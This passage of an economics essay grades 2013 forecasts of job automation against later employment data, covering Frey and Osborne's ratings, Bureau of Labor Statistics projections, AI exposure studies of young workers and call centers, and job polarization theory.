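| Customer service representatives | 0.55 | 0.44 | −7% |
| Telemarketers | 0.99 | 0.40 | −51% |
| Mathematicians | 0.05 | 0.39 | −16% |
| Dishwashers | 0.77 | 0.02 | −8% |
| Roofers | 0.90 | 0.01 | +5% |
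| Cement masons and concrete finishers | 0.94 | 0.01 | +5% |

The average applicability score was 0.29 for low-risk occupations, 0.21 for moderate-risk ones and 0.17 for high-risk ones. This order is the reverse of Frey and Osborne's, although the sample is made up of extremes, which probably exaggerates the reversal.

Other researchers using different methods found much the same order. Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, scored 19,000 O\*NET tasks using Moravec's paradox, the observation that reasoning is easier for computers than the movement and perception that humans barely notice. Management, science and engineering jobs scored as the most exposed, and maintenance, farming and construction jobs as the least. Higher-paid jobs were generally more exposed, whereas Frey and Osborne found that lower-paid jobs were at greater risk.

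Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026) measured occupations' exposure by combining what language models could do with what people use them for at work. Workers in the most exposed occupations were more likely to be older, female, highly educated and well paid. People used models for only a fraction of the tasks the models could already handle. According to Broady and colleagues, Anthropic estimated that nearly three-quarters of programming tasks could be automated, though Frey and Osborne had rated software developers as safe.

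Telemarketers, telephone operators and new accounts clerks were near the top of the list in 2013 and still score high on AI applicability, as do technical writers, whom Frey and Osborne put at 0.89. The largest changes were at the two ends of the pay scale. Writers, mathematicians and software developers moved from safe to exposed, while many manual jobs moved the other way.

The social bottleneck is harder to judge than the creative one. Broady and colleagues cite a 2025 University of Geneva experiment in which several language models averaged 82 percent on tests of emotional intelligence, while people averaged about 56 percent. A written test is much more like answering a customer's email than calming a frightened child. Social tasks done through text turned out to be easier for machines than other social tasks, but Frey and Osborne used the same few ratings for both.

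The occupations most exposed to generative AI have not so far lost jobs overall. Employment in those with the highest Copilot scores rose about 4 percent between 2019 and 2024, while it fell about 1 percent in those with the lowest. Most of that growth came before generative AI could have had much influence, so later data are more useful for judging its effect.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

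The most closely watched of the later data come from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms with more than 26 million American workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed a fixed group of ADP's client firms, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of their work a language model could help with, using GPT-4's ratings of O\*NET tasks.

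They found no economy-wide loss of jobs. Total employment at these firms rose by about 6 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 4 percent. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations was therefore about 19 percent lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with the rest. Older workers had no comparable gap.

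Firms seem to have opened the gap by hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, and pay hardly changed. The gap was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues identified from records of how people use Anthropic's Claude. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where people mostly use AI to help them do the work themselves.

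One proposed explanation is that language models are good at the sort of knowledge found in textbooks and manuals, which is most of what a new graduate has to offer, while experienced workers also know things that nobody has written down. This would reverse the older pattern, in which a college education protected people from being replaced by computers.

The 13 percent decline emphasized in the first version of the paper, in August 2025, can't be compared directly with the 19 percent, because it came from a regression that adjusted for changes at each firm, while the 19 percent is a simple comparison. By the simple method, the gap was 15 percent in July 2025, so it has grown by four points in eleven months.

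Critics have raised several objections, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept some of them. The gap shrinks when they account for education. Young workers in exposed and unexposed occupations were already on somewhat different paths before ChatGPT, especially around the pandemic. The gap is also larger in ADP's data than in national surveys, and their sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. In their summary of the revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, they added that estimates adjusting for firms' overall hiring had become more sensitive to the choice of method. They call their findings descriptive and don't claim to have measured AI's effect.

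Some rival explanations look weaker than they did a year ago. Rising interest rates hit technology firms hard in 2022 and 2023, but the gap kept widening long after rates peaked, and it remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude technology firms and all computer occupations. The later fall was also more than a correction of the pandemic hiring boom, because the exposed occupations had already returned to about their pre-pandemic position relative to the others by November 2022.

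The hardest objection to settle concerns education. Most exposed jobs require a degree, so a slump in graduate hiring for any reason would look like an effect of AI. But if AI replaces knowledge people acquire at college, controlling for education removes part of the effect researchers are trying to measure.

Studies of unemployment have found smaller effects. In *AI and Jobs* (2025), the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank, calculated that unemployment among the fifth of workers most exposed to AI rose by 0.30 percentage points between 2022 and early 2025, and that it rose faster among the least exposed fifth. Anthropic found no systematic increase in unemployment among highly exposed workers since late 2022, but found tentative signs of slower hiring of young people in exposed occupations.

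These results may be less contradictory than they look. Unemployment statistics by occupation generally classify people by their last job, so a graduate who never gets a first job as a programmer does not count as an unemployed programmer. The unemployment insurance records that Frank and colleagues used also leave out most such graduates, because people without a work history rarely qualify for benefits. If firms are adjusting mainly by not hiring, the effect should appear first in employment by age and might barely appear in unemployment by occupation.

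### Call centers

Call centers are a good test because old and new forecasts agree about them. Frey and Osborne rated telemarketers at high risk and customer service representatives at moderate risk, and chatbots can now handle at least part of both jobs.

Global call-center headcount was 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak, according to *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published by the workforce data company Revelio Labs in October 2026. Headcount was lower than a year earlier in only eight of the company's 70 quarterly readings since 2009, all in the last two years. The latest decline was the steepest.

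The decline started in rich countries. In middle-income countries, call-center employment grew in step with other office work until ChatGPT came out, then stalled or fell while other office work kept growing. A general slowdown in office work is therefore an unlikely cause, but there may be others, such as customers moving to apps and websites. Of the call-center workers in these countries who moved to another job, only about 11 percent went into better-paid work such as technical support or software. Half went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money.

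The decline is not universal. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) reported in November that outsourcing employment in the Philippines was still growing and that the industry employed about 1.9 million people in 2025. That figure includes other kinds of office and technology work, so call center employment could still be shrinking. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune (2026) that AI might be helping offshore workers by making it easier to trade services across languages. Benjamin Shestakofsky, a sociologist at Cornell, gave more weight to the technology's weaknesses.

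If Harrington is right, a firm could use AI to move a telemarketing job from Ohio to Manila instead of eliminating it. The American telemarketer would be out of work either way, but offshoring would make the forecast for US occupations look right about the job losses and partly wrong about their cause.

A fall of about 5 percent in under three years is modest for one of the most exposed occupations in the world, but it is recent and speeding up.

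### Grading the ratings

Frey and Osborne's ranking of occupations was partly right. Occupations with higher probabilities of automation did grow more slowly before 2020, and employment of telemarketers, switchboard operators and proofreaders has since fallen by a third to a half. But most of the ranking's correct predictions were about office work, which an economist using the older distinction between routine and nonroutine tasks would also have predicted to decline. Where the two approaches disagreed, the ranking did poorly. It was wrong about personal care aides, overrated the risk to many manual workers, and gave a near-zero probability to writers and software developers, whose work is now among the most exposed to AI.

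It is still unclear whether machines could do the work of 47 percent of jobs, and employment counts can't settle the question. The claim that computers would replace the high-risk occupations "relatively soon" was wrong if it meant within ten years, by September 2023. Employment in those occupations grew in the first half of that period, and neither the Chicago Fed's sample nor the ADP payrolls show a collapse afterwards.

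Frey and Osborne expected creative and social tasks to resist automation for at least ten years. They were wrong about creative tasks and about social tasks done in writing, as ChatGPT arrived after nine years. Their forecast for physical work has held so far, but it runs until 2033. They were also wrong that creative and social tasks would be automated last. By 2024 software was writing computer code, while the number of industrial truck and tractor operators, mostly forklift drivers, was 28 percent higher than in 2019, even though Frey and Osborne had given the occupation a 0.93 probability of automation.

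## Government projections based on past trends

In December 2013, three months after Frey and Osborne's paper came out, the Bureau of Labor Statistics published *Occupational employment projections to 2022* (Richards and Terkanian, 2013). It projected that over the coming decade 667 occupations would grow, 151 would decline, and total employment would rise from 145.4 million jobs to 161.0 million. The Bureau and the Oxford researchers disagreed sharply on some occupations. The Oxford workshop had labeled paralegals automatable, but the Bureau expected their number to grow 16.7 percent by 2022. Frey and Osborne had put personal care aides at high risk, but the Bureau expected that occupation to add 580,800 jobs, more than any other.

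### From population to occupations

The method that the Bureau of Labor Statistics described in early 2013 starts with the whole economy and works down to individual occupations. The Bureau's economists first project the labor force by multiplying the Census Bureau's population projection for each group by the share of that group they expect to be working or looking for work.

The Bureau then projects the size of the economy in the target year. It assumes full employment because it does not try to guess whether that year will fall in a boom or a slump. It splits the total into purchases by households, businesses, governments and foreign buyers. Input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, convert those purchases into output for each industry, since more cars require more steel and more steel requires more electricity. Models of roughly 200 industries turn output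 into jobs, and the Bureau adjusts the results so they add up to the economy-wide total.

The last step uses staffing patterns, the share of each industry's jobs that each occupation holds:

jobs in an occupation = sum over all industries of (industry's jobs × occupation's share of those jobs)

Analysts review each occupation's share of an industry's jobs and raise or lower some shares by hand, and most of the judgement about technology enters at this step. Fallers, the workers who cut down trees, held 8.7 percent of logging jobs in 2012. Richards and Terkanian lowered that share to 5.2 percent for 2022 because machines were replacing hand tools. As a result, they projected a 46.5 percent fall in the number of fallers in logging, compared with a 9.3 percent fall in logging employment overall. They raised paralegals' share of jobs in legal services from 17.7 to 19.9 percent because firms were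 giving paralegals work that other legal staff used to do.

This makes the projections the natural baseline for bolder forecasts. They give a number and a date for every occupation, and they allow for a growing and aging population, which most writers on automation left out. According to the Bureau, all comparable projections derive from its own. A forecast that computers will transform an occupation implies that the Bureau's number is wrong, and it is useful only if it turns out to be more accurate.

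The baseline assumes full employment, however, so its total number of jobs depends almost entirely on the size of the labor force. In 2013 the Bureau could not have projected mass unemployment even if its analysts had expected it, so only the later employment records are evidence against that fear.

### Handel's 27 examples

In 2022 Handel, the Bureau economist who had criticized the Oxford study, examined 27 occupations that popular works on automation often cited as examples. They included truck drivers, cashiers, translators and telemarketers, and together accounted for about a fifth of American jobs. He compared their growth from 2008 to 2018 with the Bureau's projections from the start of the decade.

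The occupations grew 7.5 percent as a group, against a projected 7.8 percent, but the projections for individual occupations were much further off. The table also gives growth in the previous decade, from a survey that leaves out the self-employed.

| Occupation | Growth 1999–2009 | Projected 2008–18 | Actual 2008–18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All occupations | 10.5% | 10.1% | 6.6% |
| The 27 examples | 8.5% | 7.8% | 7.5% |
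| Interpreters and translators | 193.3% | 22.2% | 49.4% |
| Customer service representatives | 22.7% | 17.7% | 32.0% |
| Freight and stock laborers | 4.9% | −0.8% | 27.5% |
| Heavy truck drivers | −0.5% | 12.9% | 8.9% |
| Journalists | −19.6% | −6.3% | −28.3% |
| Computer programmers | −30.4% | −2.9% | −41.3% |
| Telemarketers | −36.6% | −11.1% | −50.9% |

Handel said the projections performed strongly for the whole group, but this was partly luck. The Bureau had expected the 27 occupations to grow more slowly than the rest of the economy, but they grew slightly faster. The group total still came out right because the Bureau had overestimated growth in the rest of the economy. Handel divided the group into ten occupations that only robots and newer AI seemed to threaten, such as cleaners and truck drivers, and 17 that older computing had already changed. The first set grew 13.9 percent, against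 a projected 8.7 percent, and the second grew 2.7 percent, against a projected 7.1 percent.

The jobs supposedly threatened by the newest machines did better than the Bureau had expected, which counts against the automation books. But in most of the rows above, the Bureau got the direction of change right and greatly underestimated its size. For all three shrinking occupations, continuing the previous decade's rate of decline would have come closer than the official projection. Although the Bureau's method relies on past trends, in these cases it mostly discounted them.

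The Bureau's researchers attributed most of the fall in telemarketers to "do not call" registries and caller ID, not automation, and most of the decline in programmers to offshoring. The number of application software developers rose by 429,000 while the number of programmers fell by 176,000, so some programmers may also have become developers, at least in the statistics.

Handel's figure for surgeons is probably unreliable. His table shows their number falling by 30 percent, from 54,500 to 38,200, when the Bureau had projected a 17 percent rise. The government revised its classification of occupations between the two counts, and Handel warns that such revisions can make periods hard to compare. The American Medical Association's count of doctors who mainly treat patients rose by about a third between 2000 and 2019, so such a large drop in surgeons is hard to believe. Handel doubted that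 robots had anything to do with the reported decline.

### What a 47 percent loss would have required

Handel also measured how often occupations shrink quickly. Of the 669 he could follow from 1999 to 2018, about 15 percent lost a quarter or more of their jobs per decade. These occupations were mostly small and held only 9 percent of all jobs in 1999.

He read Frey and Osborne's 47 percent as a forecast that total employment would fall by that much in 20 years. That works out to a compounded fall of about 27 percent per decade, or 3.1 percent per year. American jobs would have had to disappear, on average, at a rate that only the worst-hit 9 percent had experienced.

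Frey and Osborne expected displaced workers to move into other jobs, so a fairer test counts only the losses in shrinking occupations. If all 65 million high-risk jobs of 2010 had disappeared within 20 years, the average yearly loss would have been 2.35 percent of total 2010 employment. Between 1999 and 2018, the occupations that shrank by more than 5 percent lost 8.5 million jobs, or about 0.4 percent of total 1999 employment per year. The high-risk occupations would have had to lose jobs about six times as fast, and the 8.5 million includes jobs lost to trade and offshoring.

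Older technology caused most of the collapses that did occur. Employment of telephone operators fell by 90 percent over the 19 years, of word processors and typists by 80 percent, and of data entry keyers by 66 percent. Those declines took decades, and all the occupations that shrank by more than 45 percent together lost jobs equal to 3.8 percent of 1999 employment.

Base rates like these come from a period before software could write, so they can't rule out a faster decline. But anyone predicting one in 2013 was predicting a break from past trends, and needed more evidence for it than a list of jobs that machines might be able to do.

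### The 2012 to 2022 projections

In December 2013, the Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that the economy would have 161.0 million jobs in 2022. The actual number was 164.5 million, according to the Bureau's article *Industry and occupational employment projections overview and highlights, 2022–32*, so the projection was about 2 percent too low. The error looks larger when measured as growth. The Bureau's *Occupational Projections Evaluation* reports that employment grew 13.2 percent, compared with a projected 10.8 percent.

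Two other evaluations explain nearly all of the gap. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor Force Projections Evaluation* shows that the labor force ended up about 0.8 million people larger than projected. The Bureau's *Macro Projections Evaluation* (2024) shows that unemployment in 2022 was 3.6 percent, not the projected 5.4, which accounts for about another 3 million workers. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that unemployment at full employment was 4.4 percent. So more than half of the unemployment error came from the Bureau overestimating unemployment at full employment, and the rest came from an unusually tight labor market after the pandemic.

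The pandemic did not make the automation forecasts come true or invalidate the Bureau's. It came and went within the decade, and by 2022 even restaurants, hotels and entertainment employed 800,000 more people than the Bureau had projected. Total output was $20.0 trillion in 2012 dollars, close to the projected $20.1 trillion, but producing it took 3.5 million more jobs than expected, so output per job was about 2.5 percent lower than projected. If machines had been replacing people faster than the Bureau assumed, output per job should have been higher than projected.

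The errors for single industries were larger. The Bureau of Labor Statistics compared wage and salary jobs, excluding farms:

| Sector | Projected for 2022 (thousands) | Actual 2022 (thousands) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mining | 922 | 560 | 65% too high |
| Transportation and warehousing | 4,742 | 6,651 | 29% too low |
| Federal government | 2,407 | 2,869 | 16% too low |
| Information | 2,612 | 3,074 | 15% too low |
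| Manufacturing | 11,369 | 12,826 | 11% too low |
| Health care and social assistance | 21,966 | 20,555 | 7% too high |
| All sectors | 149,751 | 153,186 | 2% too low |

The manufacturing result would have surprised people most in 2013. The Bureau expected factories to lose jobs over the decade, but they gained them. In warehousing, the pandemic surely added to the error, because people confined to their homes ordered more online. But Handel's figures show that the Bureau had already badly underestimated employment of freight and stock laborers by 2018, so it had underestimated the effect of online shopping even before the pandemic.

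The Bureau correctly projected the direction of growth for 77 percent of occupational groups. But in 2013 it had projected growth for 21 of the 22 major groups, so a guess that every group would grow would have been about as accurate.

A harder test is to compare the projections with a naive model, described in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Methods of Projections Evaluation*, which assumes that every occupation keeps its existing share of all jobs. For each major group, the Bureau measured the gap between the projected and actual share of employment, then added up the gaps. Its own projections scored 8.7 percentage points and the naive model 10.1. Each misplaced job counts twice in that sum, once in the group with too many and once in the group with too few, so the Bureau put about 4.4 percent of jobs in the wrong group and the naive model about 5 percent. For detailed occupations the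 Bureau's advantage was smaller, 17.1 points against 17.8, although its projections were closer than the naive model's for 432 of the 748 occupations it could compare.

The largest gaps between projected and actual shares were in management, sales and office support. Sales and office occupations lost share, as the Bureau expected, but it had projected only about a fifth of the decline in sales and under a third of the decline in office work. Managers gained more than a point of share, when the Bureau had expected them to lose a little. These are the same cautious errors as in Handel's table, on a larger scale. The share of production workers, however, was almost exactly as projected. All of these comparisons are inexact because the occupational codes changed in 2018 and the Bureau could use only occupations whose codes matched.

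Under the grading rules, the Bureau's projected total was right to within 2 percent, and its projected shifts between occupations were partly right. The Bureau clearly did better than Frey and Osborne on personal care aides, whose numbers had by 2018 already passed the 1.77 million it projected for 2022. It did no better than they did on forklift and other industrial truck operators, projecting a 2.7 percent decline when the number of operators rose.

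### Turning points and artificial intelligence

Frey and Osborne thought that the Bureau's projections lag behind technology. Economists have long made the broader objection that methods based on past data miss changes in a trend.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Industry Projections* lists four earlier sets of projections, all of which overestimated total job growth. For 2002 to 2012, the Bureau projected growth of 1.54 percent a year, but a severe recession during that period held it to 0.28 percent. The projections that began in the weak years after the recession were too low. For 2014 to 2024, the Bureau's *Occupational Projections Evaluation* reports projected job growth of 6.5 percent over the whole period and actual growth of 12.9 percent. This was the largest recent miss in the occupational projections, although the Bureau had the direction right for 86 percent of groups. *The quality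 of BLS projections* (Rosenthal 1999), a history by the official then in charge of the projections, found that the Bureau projected broad trends fairly accurately but had not become more accurate over time.

Single occupations now test the objection better than recessions do. The number of translators grew by nearly half from 2008 to 2018, and the Bureau projected another 20 percent from 2019 to 2029. By 2024, it had instead fallen by 9 percent, according to the Chicago Fed's comparison. Telemarketer jobs were projected to decline by 14 percent over the same ten years but had fallen by 51 percent after five. The decline in translators looks like a real turning point, probably caused by technology, though the pandemic also fell in those years. Frey and Osborne, who had rated translators at moderate risk, did not predict it either.

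In its *Employment Projections and Occupational Outlook Handbook News Release* (2026), issued in August, the Bureau assumes that technology will progress at its historical pace. It acknowledges that if progress were much faster, its methods would be "unlikely to yield reasonable results". It also says that faster productivity growth would make little difference to its numbers. Because the projections assume full employment, if AI raised productivity equally in every industry, the whole gain would become extra output and employment would stay the same. Uneven gains would move jobs between industries, but the Bureau says it has no data on how uneven they will be.

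AI therefore affects the projections mainly through the staffing patterns, which analysts change only on convincing evidence. Even so, the projections have changed a lot since 2013, when the Bureau expected office and administrative support employment to grow by 6.8 percent in a decade. It now expects employment in the group to shrink by 4.0 percent, or 752,100 jobs, between 2025 and 2035, while total employment grows by 3.5 percent. The true decline could easily be larger, given how far the Bureau underestimated the last shift out of office work.

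When the pandemic upset its projections in 2020, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2020) could not rerun its full model, but it produced two alternative scenarios, one with moderate effects and one with strong effects. It did not publish a similar pair in its 2026 release, where it described adjustments for uneven AI gains as highly speculative. The pandemic scenarios were speculative too, and a student choosing a course in 2026 might well prefer two speculative scenarios to a single projection.

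The Bureau of Labor Statistics rates every occupation's exposure to AI separately from its projections. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* combine five outside measures, including the Microsoft and Anthropic usage data, into four levels from low to very high. TechInformed, a trade publication, counted 206 occupations at the top level, including customer service representatives and web developers. The Bureau says the ratings are not forecasts of employment, pay or adoption. Three of the five measures are based on what AI could do in mid-2023 or earlier, while the projections that the ratings accompany run to 2035.

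## Job polarization: theory and wage data

The Bureau's analysts worked mostly from past trends. Autor and his co-authors also had a theory of why employment had been growing in high-paid and low-paid occupations and shrinking in between, a pattern called job polarization. Some people who accepted the theory expected the middle of the labor market to keep shrinking for decades, but Autor expected polarization to end. The theory has different implications for jobs and for pay, so a forecast could be right about one and wrong about the other.

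### The task model

In the model, programmers can automate only routine tasks, because they have to write down the rules. In *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, Autor (2014) named the main obstacle to automating other tasks after the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who observed that people know more than they can tell. For example, most people can crack an egg on the edge of a bowl, but nobody can state the full set of rules for doing it.

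Computers replace people in routine tasks, which make up much of the work in many middle-paid jobs, such as clerical work and repetitive production. Abstract tasks require problem-solving, intuition or persuasion, and are typical of managers, professionals and technicians. Computers help these workers. For example, a doctor who can call up test results in seconds has more time to interpret them. Computers barely affect manual tasks, which in the model's sense require people to adapt to their surroundings and deal with others in person, as cleaners, waiters and home health aides do.

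The model therefore predicts that as computing gets cheaper, there will be fewer middle-paid jobs and more low-paid and high-paid ones. Some of the people who would have held middle-paid jobs take low-paid service work instead, and professionals' rising incomes increase the demand for restaurant meals and cleaning.

Pay doesn't have to rise with employment. Autor listed three things that decide whether workers gain when machines take over part of the work in their field: whether the remaining tasks become more valuable, whether customers buy much more as the work gets cheaper, and how easily other people can enter the occupation. All three favor professionals, whose work takes five to ten years of training to enter, but do little for cleaners. Almost anyone can learn to clean, so a rise in pay attracts more applicants, which holds pay down. Autor therefore expected computers to raise employment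 in low-paid jobs without raising wages there, "except in tight labor markets", when employers have to compete for workers.

The data up to 2012 fitted the theory's predictions about employment well. Sales, office, production and laboring jobs fell from 60 percent of American employment in 1979 to 46 percent in 2012. In all 16 European countries that Autor cited, middle-paid occupations lost share between 1993 and 2010.

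### Measuring how routine a job is

To test the model, economists need a number for each occupation. In *The Growth of Low-Skill Service Jobs* (2013), Autor and David Dorn used an index of routine task intensity:

RTI = ln(routine) − ln(manual) − ln(abstract)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the three inputs are scores for how much of each kind of task the occupation required in 1980. Autor and Dorn took the scores from the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, the government handbook that O\*NET later replaced.

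Suppose a bookkeeping clerk scores 8 for routine tasks, 1 for manual and 2 for abstract. (All scores here are invented.) The index is ln 8 − ln 1 − ln 2 = 2.08 − 0 − 0.69 = 1.39. A hotel cleaner with scores of 2, 5 and 1 gets −0.92, and a manager with scores of 2, 1 and 8 gets −1.39. The cleaner and the manager do very different work, but both have a low index, so the model predicts that both of their occupations will grow relative to the clerk's.

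Under this formula, an occupation that scores twice as high as another on all three kinds of task has an index 0.69 lower, so it counts as less routine. The index also describes occupations as they were in 1980, so it doesn't reflect later changes in what computers can do. Even so, in Coelli and Borland's regressions, the split between routine and nonroutine work explained job growth after 2013 better than Frey and Osborne's probabilities did.

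### The forecasts

The simplest forecast was that polarization would continue. Autor's 2010 report for the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, described two decades of employment growing at the top and bottom and opportunities shrinking in the middle. The trend looked stable, and Autor later calculated that the shifts between ten broad occupational groups from 1999 to 2007 had a correlation of 0.80 with those from 2007 to 2012, despite the recession.

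Cowen extended the pattern to incomes, predicting great wealth for 10 to 15 percent of Americans and stagnant or falling pay for most others. Wages had already been diverging in a similar way. According to the wage series in the Economic Policy Institute's *Low-wage workers faced worsening affordability in 2025 as wage growth stalled*, the median hourly wage in 2012 was only 10.6 percent higher than in 1979, after inflation. The wage at the 10th percentile, which nine in ten workers earn more than, was 2.6 percent lower than in 1979, while the wage at the 90th percentile was 36.2 percent higher.

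Frey and Osborne also forecast that polarization would end, but this received much less attention than their 47 percent estimate. Their probabilities of automation were highest for low-paid occupations, so they expected the next machines to take jobs at the bottom of the wage scale as well as in the middle.

Autor also wrote in 2014 that polarization "will not continue indefinitely", but for nearly the opposite reason. He thought middle-paid work would stabilize. Many middle-paid jobs combine routine technical tasks with dealing with people and solving problems, and he argued that employers could not easily separate the two without a large drop in quality. His example was the technical support agent who can only read out what is on the screen. He expected jobs such as radiology technician, phlebotomist, plumber and electrician to survive, and a significant layer of middle-skill work to persist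 "in coming decades".

Paul Beaudry, David Green and Benjamin Sand were more pessimistic about high-skilled work. In a 2013 working paper, *The Great Reversal in the Demand for Skill and Cognitive Tasks*, they argued that demand for it had already begun to fall around 2000. In their model, companies need many managers and problem-solvers while they install and adapt to a new technology, and fewer once it is running. Graduates then take less skilled jobs and push other workers further down.

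Autor accepted that the share of college-educated workers in abstract occupations fell by more than a percentage point between 1999 and 2012, while the share in manual occupations rose by 1.5 points. But he doubted that a maturing technology was the cause. Investment in computers and software fell by more than a fifth relative to the economy in the two years after 2000. He thought this looked like the bursting of the technology bubble, since a maturing technology should have produced a plateau.

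### Whether polarization explained wage inequality

Some economists thought the forecasters were extending a trend that had not caused the wage inequality attributed to it. Mishel, Schmitt and Shierholz (2013), in *Assessing the Job Polarization Explanation of Growing Wage Inequality*, objected first to the timing. Middle-paid occupations had been losing share since at least 1950, but wage inequality began to rise only at the end of the 1970s. The gap between the median wage and the 10th percentile then widened sharply until about 1987 and narrowed afterwards. Middle-paid occupations' share kept falling steadily throughout, which makes their decline a poor explanation for the gap's change in direction.

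They had a similar complaint about low-paid service jobs, which were central to Autor and Dorn's explanation. Excluding public safety, these jobs made up less than 13 percent of employment in 2007, up only 2.1 points since 1979. Almost all of their wage growth came in the late 1990s, when their share of employment was flat, and most of their employment growth came in the 2000s, when their wages were falling. If rising demand had been driving both, pay and employment should have risen together.

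Autor answered with a "strong hunch" that people who lost middle-paid work in the 2000s crowded into service jobs and pushed wages down. This is plausible, and other researchers had found such moves. But if it is right, the theory fits either rising or falling pay at the bottom, depending on the supply of workers, so wage data alone are a weak test of it. In the Economic Policy Institute version of their critique, Mishel and colleagues concluded that no technology-based explanation then available could account for three decades of wage trends.

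Hunt and Nunn (2019), in *Is Employment Polarization Informative about Wage Inequality and Is Employment Really Polarizing?*, questioned whether occupations were the right thing to count. They found that 86 percent of the increase in wage inequality between 1973 and 2018 came from widening pay gaps within detailed occupations, such as among lawyers or among sales agents. Occupational averages also obscure low wages. In 1983, only three of 330 occupations had an average wage at or below the 10th percentile of individual wages.

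Hunt and Nunn sorted individual workers into four pay ranges with limits fixed after adjusting for inflation. The share of workers in the middle two ranges fell, as expected, but the share in the top range rose strongly and the share in the bottom range fell slightly. Women moved up almost continuously after 1982. Men moved down in the 1980s, up a little from 1992 to 2003, and hardly at all after that. General wage growth would push people up through fixed ranges, so this test is somewhat biased against finding polarization. But they also measured wages relative to the median, and found that wages above it kept moving further away while the gap for those below it barely changed.

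They then looked at occupations again and found that the share of employment in low-paid ones had risen only from 2002 to 2012. They attributed the apparent earlier growth to a change in the government's occupation codes in 2000. If they are right, polarization began decades after inequality started to rise, too late for computers to have caused both.

This is strong evidence against the popular claim that computers made wages more unequal by eliminating many middle-wage jobs. It is weaker evidence against the task model, because computers could have changed the mix of occupations and also widened pay gaps within them. Hunt and Nunn did not rule out an effect of technology on inequality. They also noted that workers without degrees did move toward low-paid occupations. Rising education could have hidden polarization in the data for all workers combined.

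### Employment after 2010

The best evidence on the employment forecasts is in *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market* (Deming, Ong and Summers, 2024), which uses census data to track the employment shares of low-, middle- and high-paid occupations.

| Period | Low-paid | Middle-paid | High-paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2010 | Large gain | Decline | Large gain |
| 2010–2016 | Same pattern, much weaker | Same pattern, much weaker | Same pattern, much weaker |
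| 2016–2022 | Down about 2 points | Down about 2 points | Up slightly more than 4 points |

They call the most recent pattern skill upgrading. A separate monthly survey that runs to 2024 gave similar results.

Their finding for 2000 to 2010 conflicts with Mishel and colleagues, who found growth at the bottom in the 2000s but none at the top. Autor's own charts also show no relative growth among the best-paid fifth of occupations between 1999 and 2007. The difference probably comes from how occupations are grouped, since three broad groups can show a gain at the top that a finer ranking does not. The finding that polarization ended depends less on the grouping, because the low-paid group shrank outright after 2016.

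Deming and colleagues traced the change at the bottom to service work. Growth stalled in the early 2010s in all five categories they followed: health support, protective services, food service, cleaning, and personal care. By 2024 only health support, which includes home health aides, was clearly larger than twenty years earlier.

Middle-wage occupations kept losing employment share. The share of employment in office and administrative jobs fell by 22 percent between 2012 and 2022, after falling by 12 percent in the previous decade. The number of retail sales workers fell by 850,000 between 2013 and 2023, while the economy added more than 19 million jobs. Deming and colleagues thought the likely cause of the retail decline was online shopping, helped by software that predicts what customers will buy and where to stock it.

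Forecasts that job polarization would continue as it had from 1980 to 2010 were partly right. Middle-wage work shrank as expected, but the expected growth in low-wage work stopped within a few years.

Frey and Osborne were right that polarization would end, but their explanation looks mostly wrong so far. Deming and colleagues attribute the stall in service jobs to rising wages and a shortage of workers, with at most an indirect role for technology. If machines had been replacing waiters and cleaners on a large scale, there should have been downward pressure on pay in those jobs, but it rose quickly.

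Autor's forecast was also partly right. Polarization ended, but the middle had not stabilized by 2022, and office and retail work fell faster than before. His examples from the skilled trades have done better. Blue-collar work fell from about 40 percent of employment in 1960 to 20 percent in 2010 and was still about 20 percent in 2024. That category includes drivers and warehouse workers as well as electricians, so it is only rough evidence about the trades. His forecast about mixed jobs covers the "coming decades", so it is still open.

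Beaudry, Green and Sand described the 2000s accurately, but their implied forecast that demand for cognitive skill had peaked was wrong through 2024. Jobs in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) shrank as a share of employment between 2000 and 2012, but the share rose from 6.5 percent in 2010 to nearly 10 percent in 2024. Over the same period, investment in software and computing equipment recovered to more than 4 percent of GDP, near its 2000 peak. These recoveries fit Autor's explanation of a bubble better than the explanation that companies had finished installing the technology.

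However, about 60 percent of the STEM growth came from computer occupations, which are among the most exposed to generative AI. The hiring gap among young workers in exposed jobs could turn out to be a downturn like the one Beaudry, Green and Sand dated to 2000, although it came two decades later and probably has a different cause.

### The calmest period since 1880

Deming and colleagues also measured how much the whole mix of jobs was changing. For each of 20 broad occupational groups, they took the change in its share of employment over a decade, ignored whether it was up or down, and added up the results:

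churn = sum over all groups of |share at the end − share at the start|

Sales, for example, fell from 10.8 to 9.1 percent of employment between 2012 and 2022, which adds 1.7 points. Business occupations rose from 4.4 to 5.8 percent, which adds 1.4 points.

By this measure, the years from 1990 to 2017 were the least disruptive since the series began in 1880. The most disruptive were 1940 to 1970, when farming's share of employment fell by more than 13 percentage points and road transport jobs replaced railroad jobs. The 2013 forecasts came out during the calm period, but most of the forecasters believed that the pace of change was unusually fast.

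The measure misses changes in what people do within a job, where Freeman and Ganguli found that most of the change in American work happens. It also misses movement between occupations in the same broad group, so it may not count a typist who becomes a customer service agent. These gaps affect every decade, though, and they would have to be much larger in the 2010s than in the 1950s for the two decades to have been equally turbulent. Churn rose sharply after the pandemic, and in 2024 Deming and colleagues could not say whether this was a temporary effect of Covid or an early effect of AI.

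### Pay after 2013

Cowen's forecast was about pay, and it is easy to check against the Economic Policy Institute's wage series. The table shows growth in hourly wages after inflation, calculated from that series.

| Period | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
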